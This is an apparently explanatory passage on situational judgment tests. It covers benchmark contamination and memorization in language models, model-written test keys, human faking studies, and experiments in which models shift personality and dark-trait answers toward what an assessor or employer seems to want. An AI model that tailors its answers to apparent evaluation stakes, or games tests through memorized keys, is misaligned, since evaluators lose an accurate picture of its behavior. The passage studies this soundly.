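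Asking a model to supply a missing wrong option would be more informative for an SJT. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 513 questions from MMLU, the broad academic test. They told six models which answer was correct, hid one of the wrong answers and asked for its exact wording. The models reproduced it 14 percent of the time on average.

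They also filled in a missing word from the question 47 percent of the time. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate close to zero, but a model can often guess a missing word from context. Their estimate that 72.5 percent of the questions triggered signs of memorization is therefore probably too high. In the Surbhi item, a model might easily guess that one option is to leave the job. But if it reproduced "leave the job and find one with a better environment" word for word, and did the same on many other items, prior exposure would be the obvious explanation.

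### How much recall would the STEU score require?

A simple calculation shows how much memory could matter. Suppose a model recalls the credited answer to a fraction c of the items and gets a fraction a of the others right by judgment. Its total score is

score = c + (1 − c) × a.

The six models averaged 0.78 on the STEU, and people in the original study averaged 0.60. If the models' judgment were as good as those people's, their accuracy on items they didn't recall, a, would be 0.60. Solving 0.78 = c + (1 − c) × 0.60 for the share of items recalled, c, gives 0.18/0.40 = 0.45. The models could then score 0.78 by perfectly recalling 45 percent of the items, or about 19 of the 42, without having better judgment than those people.

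This figure depends heavily on the assumption that a model without exposure would score exactly 0.60. Nothing suggests that it would, so the figure is not an estimate of how many items the models remembered. If the models would score 0.70 by judgment alone, they would need to recall only 27 percent of the items. If they had recalled 10 percent, their accuracy on the rest would be about 0.76, and contamination would have added only about two points.

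Researchers could estimate how much prior exposure to items affects a model's score by comparing its accuracy on the items it can reproduce with its accuracy on the others. They would need to control for difficulty, because the items that articles reprint as examples may be unusually clear.

### Rewording the items

Paraphrasing is the easiest way to reduce the effect of memorized wording. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions and also write versions that described the key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. The six models they tested averaged 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on the paraphrases and 54.5 percent on the indirect versions.

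Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on the paraphrases. Four models lost between 6 and 14 points, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 4 and GPT-4o gained 9. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so their wording may have been easier for it, or it may have made some of the questions clearer. There were only about 100 questions, so some of these differences could also be chance. The article's averages are also slightly inconsistent, with accuracy on the originals at 61.5 percent when averaged over models but 66.0 percent when averaged over subjects of nearly equal size. The experiment is reasonable evidence that wording affects some models' accuracy, but it is not a good measure of how much of that accuracy comes from memory.

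A model may also recognize an item after a paraphrase. In one STEM item, Reece's friend points out that her young children seem to be developing faster than Reece's. Schlegel and colleagues wrote a paraphrase that changes "Reece" to "Rosie" and "points out" to "observes." A model that had learned the credited answer to the original would probably still choose it.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of a test's questions from training data leaves behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions, which can still lead a model to the answer.

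Heavier rewording can invalidate an SJT item's key, because the experts behind the key judged the original wording and even a small change can make a different option the best. If a paraphrase makes Surbhi's colleagues hostile instead of merely unfriendly, making an effort to be friendly may no longer be the right advice. Experts would have to confirm that the answer was still correct before a lower score on the new version could show that the model had memorized the old one.

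### New items in an old format

New items prevent a model from relying on a memorized key, but it may still benefit from having seen the old ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that were equivalent to test questions but worded differently. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a programming test. None of the standard filters they tried caught more than 6.5 percent of such examples.

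Training Olmo 3 on altered versions of half of the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, raised its accuracy from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. Accuracy rose just as much on the half left out of training. Performance on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, so the model seemed to have learned something specific to MuSR. But the detective stories are a poor check on whether the learning carried over, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them throughout.

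The results differed on other tests. Exposure to reworded puzzles from a logic test hardly improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Exposure to reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy by 7 points on the unseen problems and by 12 on a different programming test. In another experiment, with more realistic amounts of exposure, three models gained about 10 or 11 points on unseen MuSR questions.

If something similar happens with SJTs, a model could learn from published items the kinds of action that expert panels usually credit, and then do well on new items. The STEU calculation would also understate the effect of exposure, because it assumes that remembering some items doesn't help with the rest.

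A higher score from this kind of learning is deserved if the learning also leads the model to give better advice, but misleading if the model improves only on questions that look like SJT items. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related test alongside the main one. For an SJT, that could be a set of similar situations in which the model writes its own response and experts rate it.

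Keeping the key private is less work than writing new items, and it keeps a model from looking up the answers. But a model can still learn the general pattern from other tests, and outsiders can't check debatable items such as situation 9. Test developers could avoid this trade-off by publishing the key after retiring the items.

### The items that ChatGPT wrote

Before ChatGPT-4 wrote its versions of the five tests, Schlegel and colleagues had it take the originals and told it the correct answers to the items it had missed. They then asked it for new situations, response options and correct answers, revised the prompts until the output had the right format, and ended up with 105 scenarios.

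To check for copying, 434 people used a seven-point scale to rate how similar the new scenarios were to the originals. Thirteen of the 105, or 12 percent, scored 5 or higher for similarity to at least one original. The share was higher for the STEM, at five of 18. In one of those five, Susan is anxious about an upcoming flight; in the original, Martina has a phobia of flying and must fly to take up a contract. The raters didn't see the response options, so the study doesn't show how closely the new options and answers followed the old ones.

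Each of the 467 participants completed both versions of one test. Scores on the two versions correlated .46 on average, from .27 for the GEMOK-Blends to .74 for GECo Regulation. Short SJTs are unreliable, which limits how highly their scores can correlate, so an average of .46 doesn't necessarily mean that the versions measure noticeably different things. The two Management versions, for example, had alphas of .49 and .43. Even if they measured exactly the same ability, their expected correlation would be only about √(.49 × .43) = .46, and the observed correlation was .42.

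The new tests varied in quality. ChatGPT's version of the STEU had an alpha of .11, compared with .41 for the original short form, so its items were barely related to one another. Overall, the new versions also correlated slightly less with other emotional intelligence tests (.24, compared with .32), although the difference could be due to chance.

The correlations support the answers that ChatGPT-4 chose. If it had marked the wrong options as correct, we wouldn't expect people who did well on the original items to do well on the new ones. It can evidently invent an emotional situation, plausible responses and a sensible correct answer, which it couldn't do just by repeating the original answer key.

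This makes it more likely that ChatGPT-4's score on the original items also reflects knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that some of those answers came from memory. ChatGPT-4 also had the original items and corrections to work from, so it was extending an existing pattern. The result applies to only one model, because the other five didn't write any items.

### Can one model write a fair test for another?

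Researchers who need items that no model has seen may have a model write them. The main danger is that the model will also write the scoring key. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models create tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy on its own test by the average for a group of reference models, then did the same for a human-made test. The ratio was higher on the models' own tests, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

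Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and so earns the point. These repeated mistakes accounted for about 67 percent of the measured bias in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. The choice of topics and the style of the questions contributed much less.

SJTs may be more vulnerable, because their answers are harder to check and different models tend to favor the same answers. All five chatbots missed the point for situation 9 of the SJT-TW. If one of them had written the key, some or all of the others would probably have earned that point, and most of the human applicants would have lost it. A model-written key could therefore favor models in general over people, not only the model that wrote it. Yuan and colleagues reduce the bias by having several models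 check one another's answers, but this can't correct a bias that all the models share.

The wording of the items could also give an advantage to the model that wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts to translate and then judge the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first. A smaller advantage remained when an independent program judged the translations, so part of it came from the texts themselves. Most of these texts were in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where the models repeated themselves a lot. They did this much less in widely used languages, so the wording of an English SJT is probably a smaller concern than its scoring key.

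Models seem more useful for drafting items than for deciding which answers deserve credit. *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for having GPT models write SJT items about five personality traits. When people took the resulting tests, reliability and validity were satisfactory for most of the traits but weaker for compliance. However, these tests don't have a best answer, and deciding which responses express a trait is easier than deciding which would work best. In a typical item of this kind, two colleagues start laughing during the test-taker's presentation, and losing one's train of thought counts toward self-consciousness.

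Even checking new items can depend on a model. *Measure what Matters* (2025) describes synthetic SJTs for testing AI systems and uses a language model to rate their quality at scale. A psychologist and a patrol officer rated a subset, and their agreement with the model averaged about .63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from no better than chance on some criteria to perfect on others.

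A fairer procedure would have several models draft the situations and options, and human experts set the scoring key without seeing the models' proposed answers. Researchers could drop any items the experts disagree on before any model takes the test. People should also take the test under the same instructions, because the human averages for the older tests don't measure how difficult the new items are.

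## Faking by human test-takers

Faking means giving answers other than one's honest ones in order to score better. A test-taker can raise her score this way even if she has never seen the SJT's items or key. For example, a man is faking if he knows he would leave his crying colleague and go to the meeting, but says he would stay because he expects that answer to earn the point. If he sincerely but wrongly believed he would stay, he would be giving a socially desirable answer without faking.

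Researchers can't tell these two men apart from their answers. Some have tried to identify fakers with questionnaires that measure how often people describe themselves in approved ways. In *Situational judgment tests and their predictiveness of college students' success*, Peeters and Lievens (2005) warn that these questionnaires also pick up real differences in personality, so they can penalize honest people who are unusually considerate.

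Most studies compare scores under different conditions. In one design, researchers tell people either to answer honestly or to "fake good", meaning to make the best possible impression. This shows how much people can fake. The other design compares applicants with people who have nothing at stake, such as current employees, to find out how much applicants actually fake. But the two groups may also differ in experience or ability.

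Telling people to fake usually produces larger effects than relying on their real-life motives to do so. Peeters and Lievens cite a meta-analysis from 2000, which predates any published study of faking on SJTs. In it, instructed faking raised scores by 0.73 standard deviations, while real-life motives raised them by 0.30. Job applicants and current employees differed by 0.17 standard deviations.

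### Students who try to get the highest score

Peeters and Lievens gave 293 Belgian psychology students an SJT with 23 items about student life. In one item, a student has so much work that he feels he will never catch up. The credited answer is to set priorities and work through them systematically. The other options are to leave some work unfinished, ask for extensions, or take a day off with friends.

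The researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to say how they would really handle each situation, and the others to answer as if they were taking a college admission exam and wanted the highest score. On a scale from −23 to +23, the honest group averaged 11.30 and the faking group 15.05. This is a large effect, which the article gives as d = 0.89, although dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation gives about 0.98.

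Faking also made the test much worse at predicting grades. Scores correlated .33 with grades in the honest group and .09 in the faking group, so they explained about 11 percent of the variance in grades in the first group and less than 1 percent in the second. Faked scores were less spread out and less reliable, but neither difference explains much of the drop. Correcting for the narrower spread raises .09 only to .11, and the lower reliability (an alpha of .48 instead of .62) would by itself reduce a correlation of .33 only to about .33 × √(.48/.62) = .29. The size of the drop is uncertain because the groups were small, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of .24 runs from about .02 to .45.

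Faking does damage because some people gain more points from it than others. If everyone gained the same number, neither their ranks nor the correlation with grades would change. The students' personality scores suggest what information the test lost. Conscientiousness correlated .48 with honest SJT scores but only .18 with faked ones. Presumably almost every student knows that someone with too much work should set priorities. Honest answers help distinguish the students who do so from those who don't, and setting priorities probably helps their grades. Much of that information disappears when everyone tries to give the answer that earns credit.

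Faking can also change who gets a place when only some people do it. Peeters and Lievens combined their two groups and found that if a college admitted only the top quarter of the students, 76 percent of those admitted would be fakers. Peeters and Lievens call their experiment a worst case, because real applicants may fake less than students who have been told to.

### Taking the same test twice

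In *Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test*, Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel had 203 students take an SJT about work twice, once honestly and once while playing an applicant for a customer-service job. Half of the students faked first. For each of 31 situations, the students marked the best and worst actions (a knowledge instruction), then the actions they would be most and least likely to take (a behavioral-tendency instruction).

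| Mean score | Honest answers | Faked answers | Faking effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would do", honest session first | 14.38 | 16.67 | 0.34 |
| "Would do", faking session first | 13.03 | 14.06 | 0.15 |
| "Should do", honest session first | 20.72 | 18.87 | −0.34 |
| "Should do", faking session first | 18.50 | 20.96 | 0.45 |

The students could fake their "would do" answers, but only moderately. Their scores on a Big Five personality questionnaire rose by 0.26 to 1.0 standard deviations, depending on the trait and the order of the sessions. Faking may be harder on an SJT because its items usually involve several traits at once, so it's less obvious which answer will look good.

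In the "should do" results, students scored about two points higher in whichever session came first, even if that was the honest one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that everyone did their best the first time. When the researchers then asked for something different, the students may have changed answers that were already right. The researchers didn't ask the students whether they had done this, so the explanation is tentative.

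The table also shows that fakers did not simply copy their "should do" answers. Students who faked first averaged 20.96 when they marked the best and worst actions, but 14.06 when they marked what they would do. If the researchers used the same key for both, as the article suggests, those students missed about seven points they apparently knew how to earn. They had both answer sheets in front of them and may have assumed the two sets of answers should differ. A real applicant who sees only one instruction wouldn't have that reason to choose answers they thought were worse.

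### How large can the effect be?

*Operational threats to the use of Situational Judgment Tests* (Hooper, Cullen and Sackett, 2006) collected the early research. In that research, people told to fake scored between 0.08 and 0.89 standard deviations higher than people told to be honest, according to *Situational judgment tests: A review of recent research* (Lievens, Peeters and Schollaert, 2008). These effects were considerably smaller than those on personality questionnaires.

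Hooper and colleagues identified four factors that could explain the wide range. SJTs were easier to fake when their purpose was more obvious, when the instructions asked what people would do, and when scores depended less on cognitive ability. Faking effects were also larger in laboratory experiments than in real selection.

The evidence about cognitive ability is not entirely consistent. Peeters and Lievens checked whether items less related to cognitive ability were easier to fake. The correlation was .26 in the opposite direction, though it wasn't statistically significant. None of their items was strongly related to ability, so the expected pattern would have been hard to detect.

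Later experiments found effects beyond the range that Hooper and colleagues reported. *Faking on a situational judgment test in a medical school selection setting* (De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a 2017 study in which faking raised "would do" scores by 0.82 or 1.09 standard deviations, depending on the order of the sessions. For "should do" scores, the effect was 0.11 when people answered honestly first and 1.31 when they faked first. So a knowledge instruction does not always prevent a large difference between honest and faked scores.

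On the GECo test about one's own emotions, the models averaged .86 and the students .56, but some students probably lost points by answering honestly. If faking had raised the students' average by 0.89 standard deviations, they would have scored about .66. An increase of 1.31 standard deviations would have brought them to about .70. If effects this large apply to the GECo, honesty could account for between a third and a half of the 30-point gap, but it probably can't account for all of it.

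Asking people to justify their answers may reduce faking. In a 2008 experiment that De Leng and colleagues also summarize, the faking effect was 1.04 standard deviations when students only picked an option and 0.61 when they also had to explain their choice. But explaining reduced faking only for situations familiar to the students.

### What should you do when a place depends on it?

A knowledge instruction should make faking harder for the same reason that a vocabulary test is hard to fake. Wanting a high score doesn't help test-takers who don't know the best response. Those who do know it can report it truthfully, even if they would never act that way themselves.

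This protection is incomplete because SJT answers are partly matters of opinion. A nurse might believe it is best to confront a careless colleague at once, but suspect that the experts who wrote the key prefer talking to him privately later. If she picks the private talk, she is faking under a knowledge instruction. She will gain a point if she is right about the experts and lose one if they agreed with her.

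The choice of instruction may matter less when the stakes are high. The medical-college candidates in *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* scored about the same under either instruction, probably because they treated both as requests for the best answer.

The "should do" version still correlated more strongly with cognitive ability, which suggests that not all candidates treated the two questions as the same. Perhaps some answered the "would do" question honestly, or let their own habits influence what they thought was best.

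*Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance in operational selection* (2021) more directly supports the idea that stakes change how people interpret the question. The gap between "would do" and "should do" scores was smaller among applicants for residency places than among residents with nothing at stake. We would expect this if applicants are less willing to admit that they wouldn't do what they know is best.

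In the medical-college study, both versions also predicted later outcomes equally well. This seems to conflict with the steep drop that Peeters and Lievens found, but the two tests may have predicted outcomes for different reasons. If a test works mainly by measuring knowledge, it should predict almost as well when people stop describing themselves honestly. The Belgian students' test seems to have worked largely by measuring how conscientious they were, so faking could weaken its predictions much more. The studies also used different people and different outcomes, so this explanation is only plausible.

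### Do real applicants fake?

Comparisons of applicants with current employees give mixed evidence of faking. De Leng and colleagues describe one study in which applicants outscored employees by 0.88 standard deviations on a paper SJT and 0.59 on a web version. In another, applicants scored 0.60 standard deviations lower than employees. Both studies asked people what they would do. The employees in the second study may have known the job better, which could easily hide any faking by the applicants.

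De Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. At a Dutch medical school, 317 applicants took an integrity SJT at a voluntary orientation day and again three months later, on the day of the admission tests. They rated four responses to each of ten situations from 1 (very inappropriate) to 6 (very appropriate).

Whether their scores rose depended on the scoring method. Scores fell by 0.23 standard deviations under the simplest method, which measures how far each rating is from the experts' average rating. They rose by 0.25 under a second method, which first adjusts for how each person uses the scale, and by 0.28 under a third, which gives credit whenever a rating falls on the same half of the scale as the experts' average.

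The difference comes from extreme ratings. On the orientation day, 52.5 percent of the ratings were a 1 or a 6, compared with 61.4 percent on the selection day. Suppose the experts' average for an admirable response is 5.2. An applicant who raises her rating from 5 to 6, perhaps to seem more principled, moves from 0.2 to 0.8 points away from that average. This lowers her score under the first method and leaves it unchanged under the third, although she has only expressed the same opinion more strongly.

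The rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation may not be due to faking. On the selection day, applicants who had taken the SJT before outscored first-time test-takers by 0.27 standard deviations under both methods that showed a rise. Practice could explain the entire increase, unless the people who came to the orientation day were already stronger applicants. The applicants also knew their SJT answers wouldn't affect admission, so they had less reason to fake than in a real selection test.

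The higher stakes didn't seem to make the scores less valid either. Among the 171 applicants who also filled in a personality questionnaire, SJT scores from the second scoring method correlated with honesty-humility at .17 on the orientation day and .24 on the selection day. However, they filled in the questionnaire while still waiting for the admission decision, and anyone who exaggerated on both the questionnaire and the SJT would have inflated the correlation.

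### Guessing what the assessors are looking for

To fake well, applicants need to know which answers will impress the assessors. Psychologists call this skill the ability to identify criteria. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the ability to correctly perceive the performance criteria while being evaluated.

Researchers measure how well candidates recognize the rating criteria by asking them, after each exercise, what they think the assessors were rating. Trained raters then compare each guess with the real criteria and score it from 0 (no fit) to 3 (complete fit). A candidate can score high without faking, for example if she works out that an exercise is about assertiveness but still behaves as she always does.

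Skill at guessing what assessors are rating can raise a candidate's score because there are often several reasonable ways to behave. Suppose two people who can be equally assertive take part in a group discussion where assessors rate assertiveness. One guesses this and argues for her proposal. The other thinks the assessors want cooperation, so he gives way and gets a low rating. Across several studies of interviews, personality questionnaires and assessment centers (where candidates act out work tasks in front of assessors), this skill correlated between .23 and .49 with how well candidates did.

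The ability to identify criteria may also be useful at work, where managers seldom spell out everything they expect. In one study, this ability correlated .27 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, while scores from the assessment center correlated .21. After the researchers controlled for the ability, assessment center scores no longer correlated significantly with job performance. It also explained 5 percent of the variance in job performance beyond what cognitive ability explained.

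Telling every candidate the criteria could make selection fairer but less accurate. Kleinmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which candidates went through two assessment centers. Scores on the first correlated .62 with scores on the second when candidates had to guess the criteria, but only .34 when they knew the criteria for the first. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical value of making candidates guess, because they had to guess again in the second center, and doing well there is not the same as doing well in a job.

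This line of research suggests that faking can reflect a useful skill as well as add error. An applicant who says what the employer wants to hear may later be good at noticing what customers and colleagues want. De Leng and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people who faked more on a personality measure also performed better at work. But the same skill could help a dishonest employee hide misconduct, so an integrity test that rewards it may select some dishonest applicants.

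The ability to understand what a test measures seems to matter much less on SJTs. Reznik, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Does understanding what a test measures make a difference?*, gave 391 people 55 items selected from five SJTs and found only a small effect. In a second study, 491 people took a complete teamwork SJT. The ability correlated weakly with their scores when the instructions described low stakes and not at all when they described high stakes. This is surprising, because people should have more reason to use the ability when the stakes are high.

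One possible explanation is that an SJT lists the possible responses. A student can see that setting priorities is better than taking a day off without realizing that the item measures conscientiousness. In an interview or a group exercise, the candidate has to come up with the behavior herself, so a wrong guess about the criteria can lead her to choose the wrong behavior from the start. Reznik and colleagues also found that how well people identified the criteria may depend more on what an item measures than on the person answering it. In that case, people would differ too little in this ability for it to have much effect on their scores.

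*The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria*, by Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert, reports some evidence for a larger role in a different kind of SJT, one designed to measure only cooperativeness. In a qualitative study of 30 people, participants' ideas about what the test was measuring seemed to shape how they judged the responses. This may help explain how some people reach their answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gain.

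### Applicants with chatbots

An applicant who takes a test at home can now ask a chatbot which answer to give. Unlike an ordinary faker, he doesn't need to know what the assessors are looking for and may not even read the situation. On the SJT-TW, copying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers would have raised the average pilot applicant's score by about 1.6 standard deviations.

The first large study of real applicants found almost no change after ChatGPT's release. *Anything you can do, I can do* (Harwood, Roulin and Iqbal, 2024) compared the responses of 107,805 people who took an SJT for admission to professional programs before or after the release. The later applicants used slightly fewer words that the researchers classed as "authentic". Their scores were no different overall, but were slightly higher when the researchers controlled for response length.

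An average over so many people can hide a lot of cheating. If one applicant in 20 used ChatGPT and gained half a standard deviation, the overall average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. Researchers could detect a change that small in a sample of this size, but they couldn't easily distinguish it from a normal difference between one year's applicants and the next.

Harwood and colleagues also had 138 people take a mock SJT with ChatGPT, with other online resources or with no help. Those who used ChatGPT scored only slightly higher. GPTZero, a popular program for detecting AI-written text, had trouble identifying their responses, and in both studies it wrongly flagged many others as AI-written. A school that relied on GPTZero could have accused honest applicants and missed some who used a chatbot.

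The finding of a small benefit may not apply to multiple-choice SJTs. These applicants had to write their responses, so they still had to turn the chatbot's advice into a convincing answer. On a multiple-choice test, they would only have to copy a letter. Chatbots have also improved a great deal since this research.

Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, looked for a similar change in large samples of job applicants who took two cognitive tests and a personality test. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, average scores barely changed, and not consistently in one direction. This makes widespread, successful cheating on those tests unlikely, but none of them was an SJT. The result also doesn't show whether applicants rarely used chatbots or used them without gaining much.

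## Whether a language model can fake

A language model's answers can move a long way toward the desirable end when a prompt asks it to make a good impression, and they can also move when the prompt only mentions a job application. Whether this counts as faking depends partly on whether faking requires intent. Faking is unlikely to explain the chatbots' high SJT scores, because the researchers asked them for the best or correct response. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to treat a model's answers to "what would you do?" as evidence of its character.

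### Three conditions

The man who falsely claims that he would stay with his crying colleague meets three conditions for faking:

1. There is an answer he would otherwise give.
2. He can tell which answer scores well.
3. His answer changes for that reason.

Researchers usually take the first condition for granted in people. A model may not have one answer that it would otherwise give, since every answer is a response to some prompt. The best evidence of a baseline would be an answer that stays the same across many neutral wordings of the question. If rewording the question changes a model's "honest" answers as much as switching from honest to fake-good instructions does, the model doesn't have much of a baseline to depart from.

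Models can meet the second condition on many tests. GPT-5 can choose questionnaire answers that produce almost exactly a target score. A chatbot that matches most of an SJT's key when asked what one should do can evidently tell which answers earn credit.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, because a prompt that raises the stakes usually changes other things too. Researchers could check whether the answer follows the announced criterion in both directions. If a model's answer is to stay with the crying colleague when the employer wants caring staff, but to leave when the employer wants people who are never late, that would be better evidence than a shift toward kindness alone, which might happen whenever a prompt sounds formal.

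### Does faking require an intention?

On one view, a test-taker is faking only if it means to mislead. A bathroom scale that reads low on a thick carpet gives a false number, but it isn't faking. Intent matters in practice because a test-taker that means to mislead will look for another way when the test changes, while one that only reacts to a phrase in the instructions may stop when the phrase is removed. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, found that models' answers changed with the apparent purpose of an assessment, but declined to interpret this as intentional impression management.

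The other view is that a measured shift in answers is enough to count as faking. Researchers who study people don't observe intentions either, and an employer who relies on an inflated score has the same problem whatever caused the inflation. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) take a similar approach in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They define socially desirable responding by the difference between two sets of answers, and treat questionnaire scores as response tendencies, not as evidence of a human-like inner disposition.

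The second view seems right for interpreting a score, provided the shift is toward answers that score well. But we can't use it to determine whether a model would work around a better-designed test. Someone worried about deliberate deception needs evidence about how the model arrives at its answers, and a difference between two averages doesn't provide it.

### Personality questionnaires in batches

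The early evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave them a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. One statement on its own gives little sign of a personality test, while 20 together make it obvious. GPT-4's answers became much more desirable as the batches grew:

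| Trait | Score, 1 item per prompt | Score, 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Salecha and colleagues showed models five random items and asked where they came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45 percent of the time. Prompt length can't fully explain why GPT-4's answers shifted when it saw five items at once, because telling it that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted them about as much even when it saw only one item.

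The baseline is less convincing. The single-item averages are all fairly close to 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale, which suggests that GPT-4 often gave noncommittal answers. It may have moved from declining to describe a personality to describing the one that post-training gave it. Naming the survey could have had the same effect, since it makes clear that the prompt asks for a self-description. GPT-4's answers would still have shifted with context, but the single-item answers wouldn't be the honest ones.

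Salecha and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply agreeing with more statements. They used negations to reverse-code every item, so that agreeing lowered the trait score. The average shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations. A tendency to agree can't explain the remaining shift, because it would mostly have pushed these scores the other way.

It's less clear why the effect halved. The standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, produced a slightly larger shift (1.22) than the all-positive version (1.15). If agreement were the reason, its shift should have fallen between those of the all-positive and all-reversed versions. The negated wording may itself have made the answers less extreme.

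### Fifty characters making a good impression

Okada and colleagues tested nine newer models, three each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. To address the baseline problem, they had each model play 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, such as someone very disorganized and a bit shy. The model answered the questionnaire as each character under both an honest instruction ("present yourself as you really are") and a fake-good instruction to appear "in the best possible light".

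The characters answered in two formats. In the first, they rated how accurately each of 60 statements described them, from 1 to 7. In the second, called graded forced choice, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which statement in each pair described them better and by how much.

The researchers paired statements that were almost equally desirable but measured different traits. "Respect others" appears with "Remain calm under pressure", and "Get back at others" with "Shirk my duties". Someone who wants to impress can claim both virtues on a rating scale, but has no obvious way to look better by choosing one over the other. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings. The two statements in a pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. In a check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated .95 with people's.

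Comparative answers need careful scoring. If every choice gives a point to one trait and withholds it from another, all test-takers end up with the same total, and nobody can be high or low on everything. Okada and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which estimates a latent score (a position on a trait that can't be observed directly) from the pattern of answers. For the ratings, the probability that a character gives a statement a rating of at least k is

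P(rating ≥ k) = 1/(1 + e^−(aθ − κ)),

where θ is the character's latent score, a is how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and κ is the threshold for that rating. A negative a handles statements where agreement signals less of the trait. For a pair, the difference between the two statements' values of aθ, divided by √2, takes the place of aθ. This puts both formats on comparable scales.

The effect size for each trait is then

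d_z = mean of (θ under fake-good − θ under honest) / standard deviation of those differences,

with the sign reversed for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more desirable score. On the rating scale, every model shifted in the desirable direction on every trait, and all 45 shifts (nine models times five traits) were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 were.

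That contrast somewhat overstates what the pairs achieved. With 50 characters and a correction for running so many tests, a shift has to reach a d_z of roughly 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues consider only shifts below 0.2 negligible, so a nonsignificant shift could still be too large to call negligible. They acknowledge that some models kept a non-negligible shift, but the reduction was large for most models.

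Okada and colleagues describe the rating-scale shifts as comparable in size to those in people told to fake, using a 2023 meta-analysis by Andrew Speer and colleagues as the benchmark. They warn that the human studies used many different questionnaires and scoring methods, and often didn't match the statements for desirability.

The effect sizes for models and people may also not be comparable. Studies of human faking often divide the average shift by the standard deviation of people's scores, while d_z divides it by the standard deviation of the shifts. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 under both instructions and correlate .90 across characters. The shifts then have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × .90) = 0.45, so an average shift of 0.5 gives a d_z of about 1.1. If the human figures use the standard deviation of scores, models that shift all their characters by a similar amount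 will appear to fake more than people whose scores rise just as much.

The pairs also had a drawback. Okada and colleagues correlated the profiles estimated under the honest instruction with the profiles they had assigned. The correlation was often higher with ratings than with pairs, although with pairs it was still at least .50 for most models. Part of the difference may be because each character gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. The researchers suggest using ratings when a test-taker has no reason to try to look good.

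Making the options equally desirable would be hard in an SJT with a best answer. Effective actions tend to be desirable, so four equally desirable options might differ little in effectiveness, leaving little basis for scoring one above another. The method would suit personality SJTs better, because they have no best answer.

The experiment also can't show that models fake of their own accord. The models were told to make a good impression, and they did. Human studies with the same instruction have the same limitation.

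### Applying for a job without instructions to fake

Popa and colleagues gave seven models about 1,000 items for each of three "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for gain), narcissism and psychopathy. Like an SJT item, each one describes a situation and offers four options, two of which express the trait. In a neutral prompt, the researchers told the model that its answers were private and that none was right or wrong. In other prompts, they presented the same items as part of a job selection or a court's psychological evaluation, without telling the model how to answer.

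When the job was at a psychological treatment center, most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic options. All seven also chose fewer psychopathic ones, though several had started near zero. The effects were weaker when a court was considering release from custody, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 chose psychopathic options slightly more often.

When another prompt described a senior leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees, most models chose more Machiavellian and narcissistic options than under the neutral prompt. This is better evidence of faking than a shift toward kindness, because the answers followed what each employer might want. When Popa and colleagues explicitly told the models to project a ruthless profile for this job, most models' scores on both traits rose by over 70 percentage points.

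The prompts may also have changed the role the model was playing. A model told that it is applying to run a harsh restructuring might answer as someone who would apply for such a job, without taking the assessment into account. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing the same job but adding that nobody involved in hiring will see the answers. A shift that remained would probably come from the role, and one that disappeared from the stakes. Popa and colleagues didn't include this comparison, and they used only one wording for each situation.

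### Can models tell that they are taking a test?

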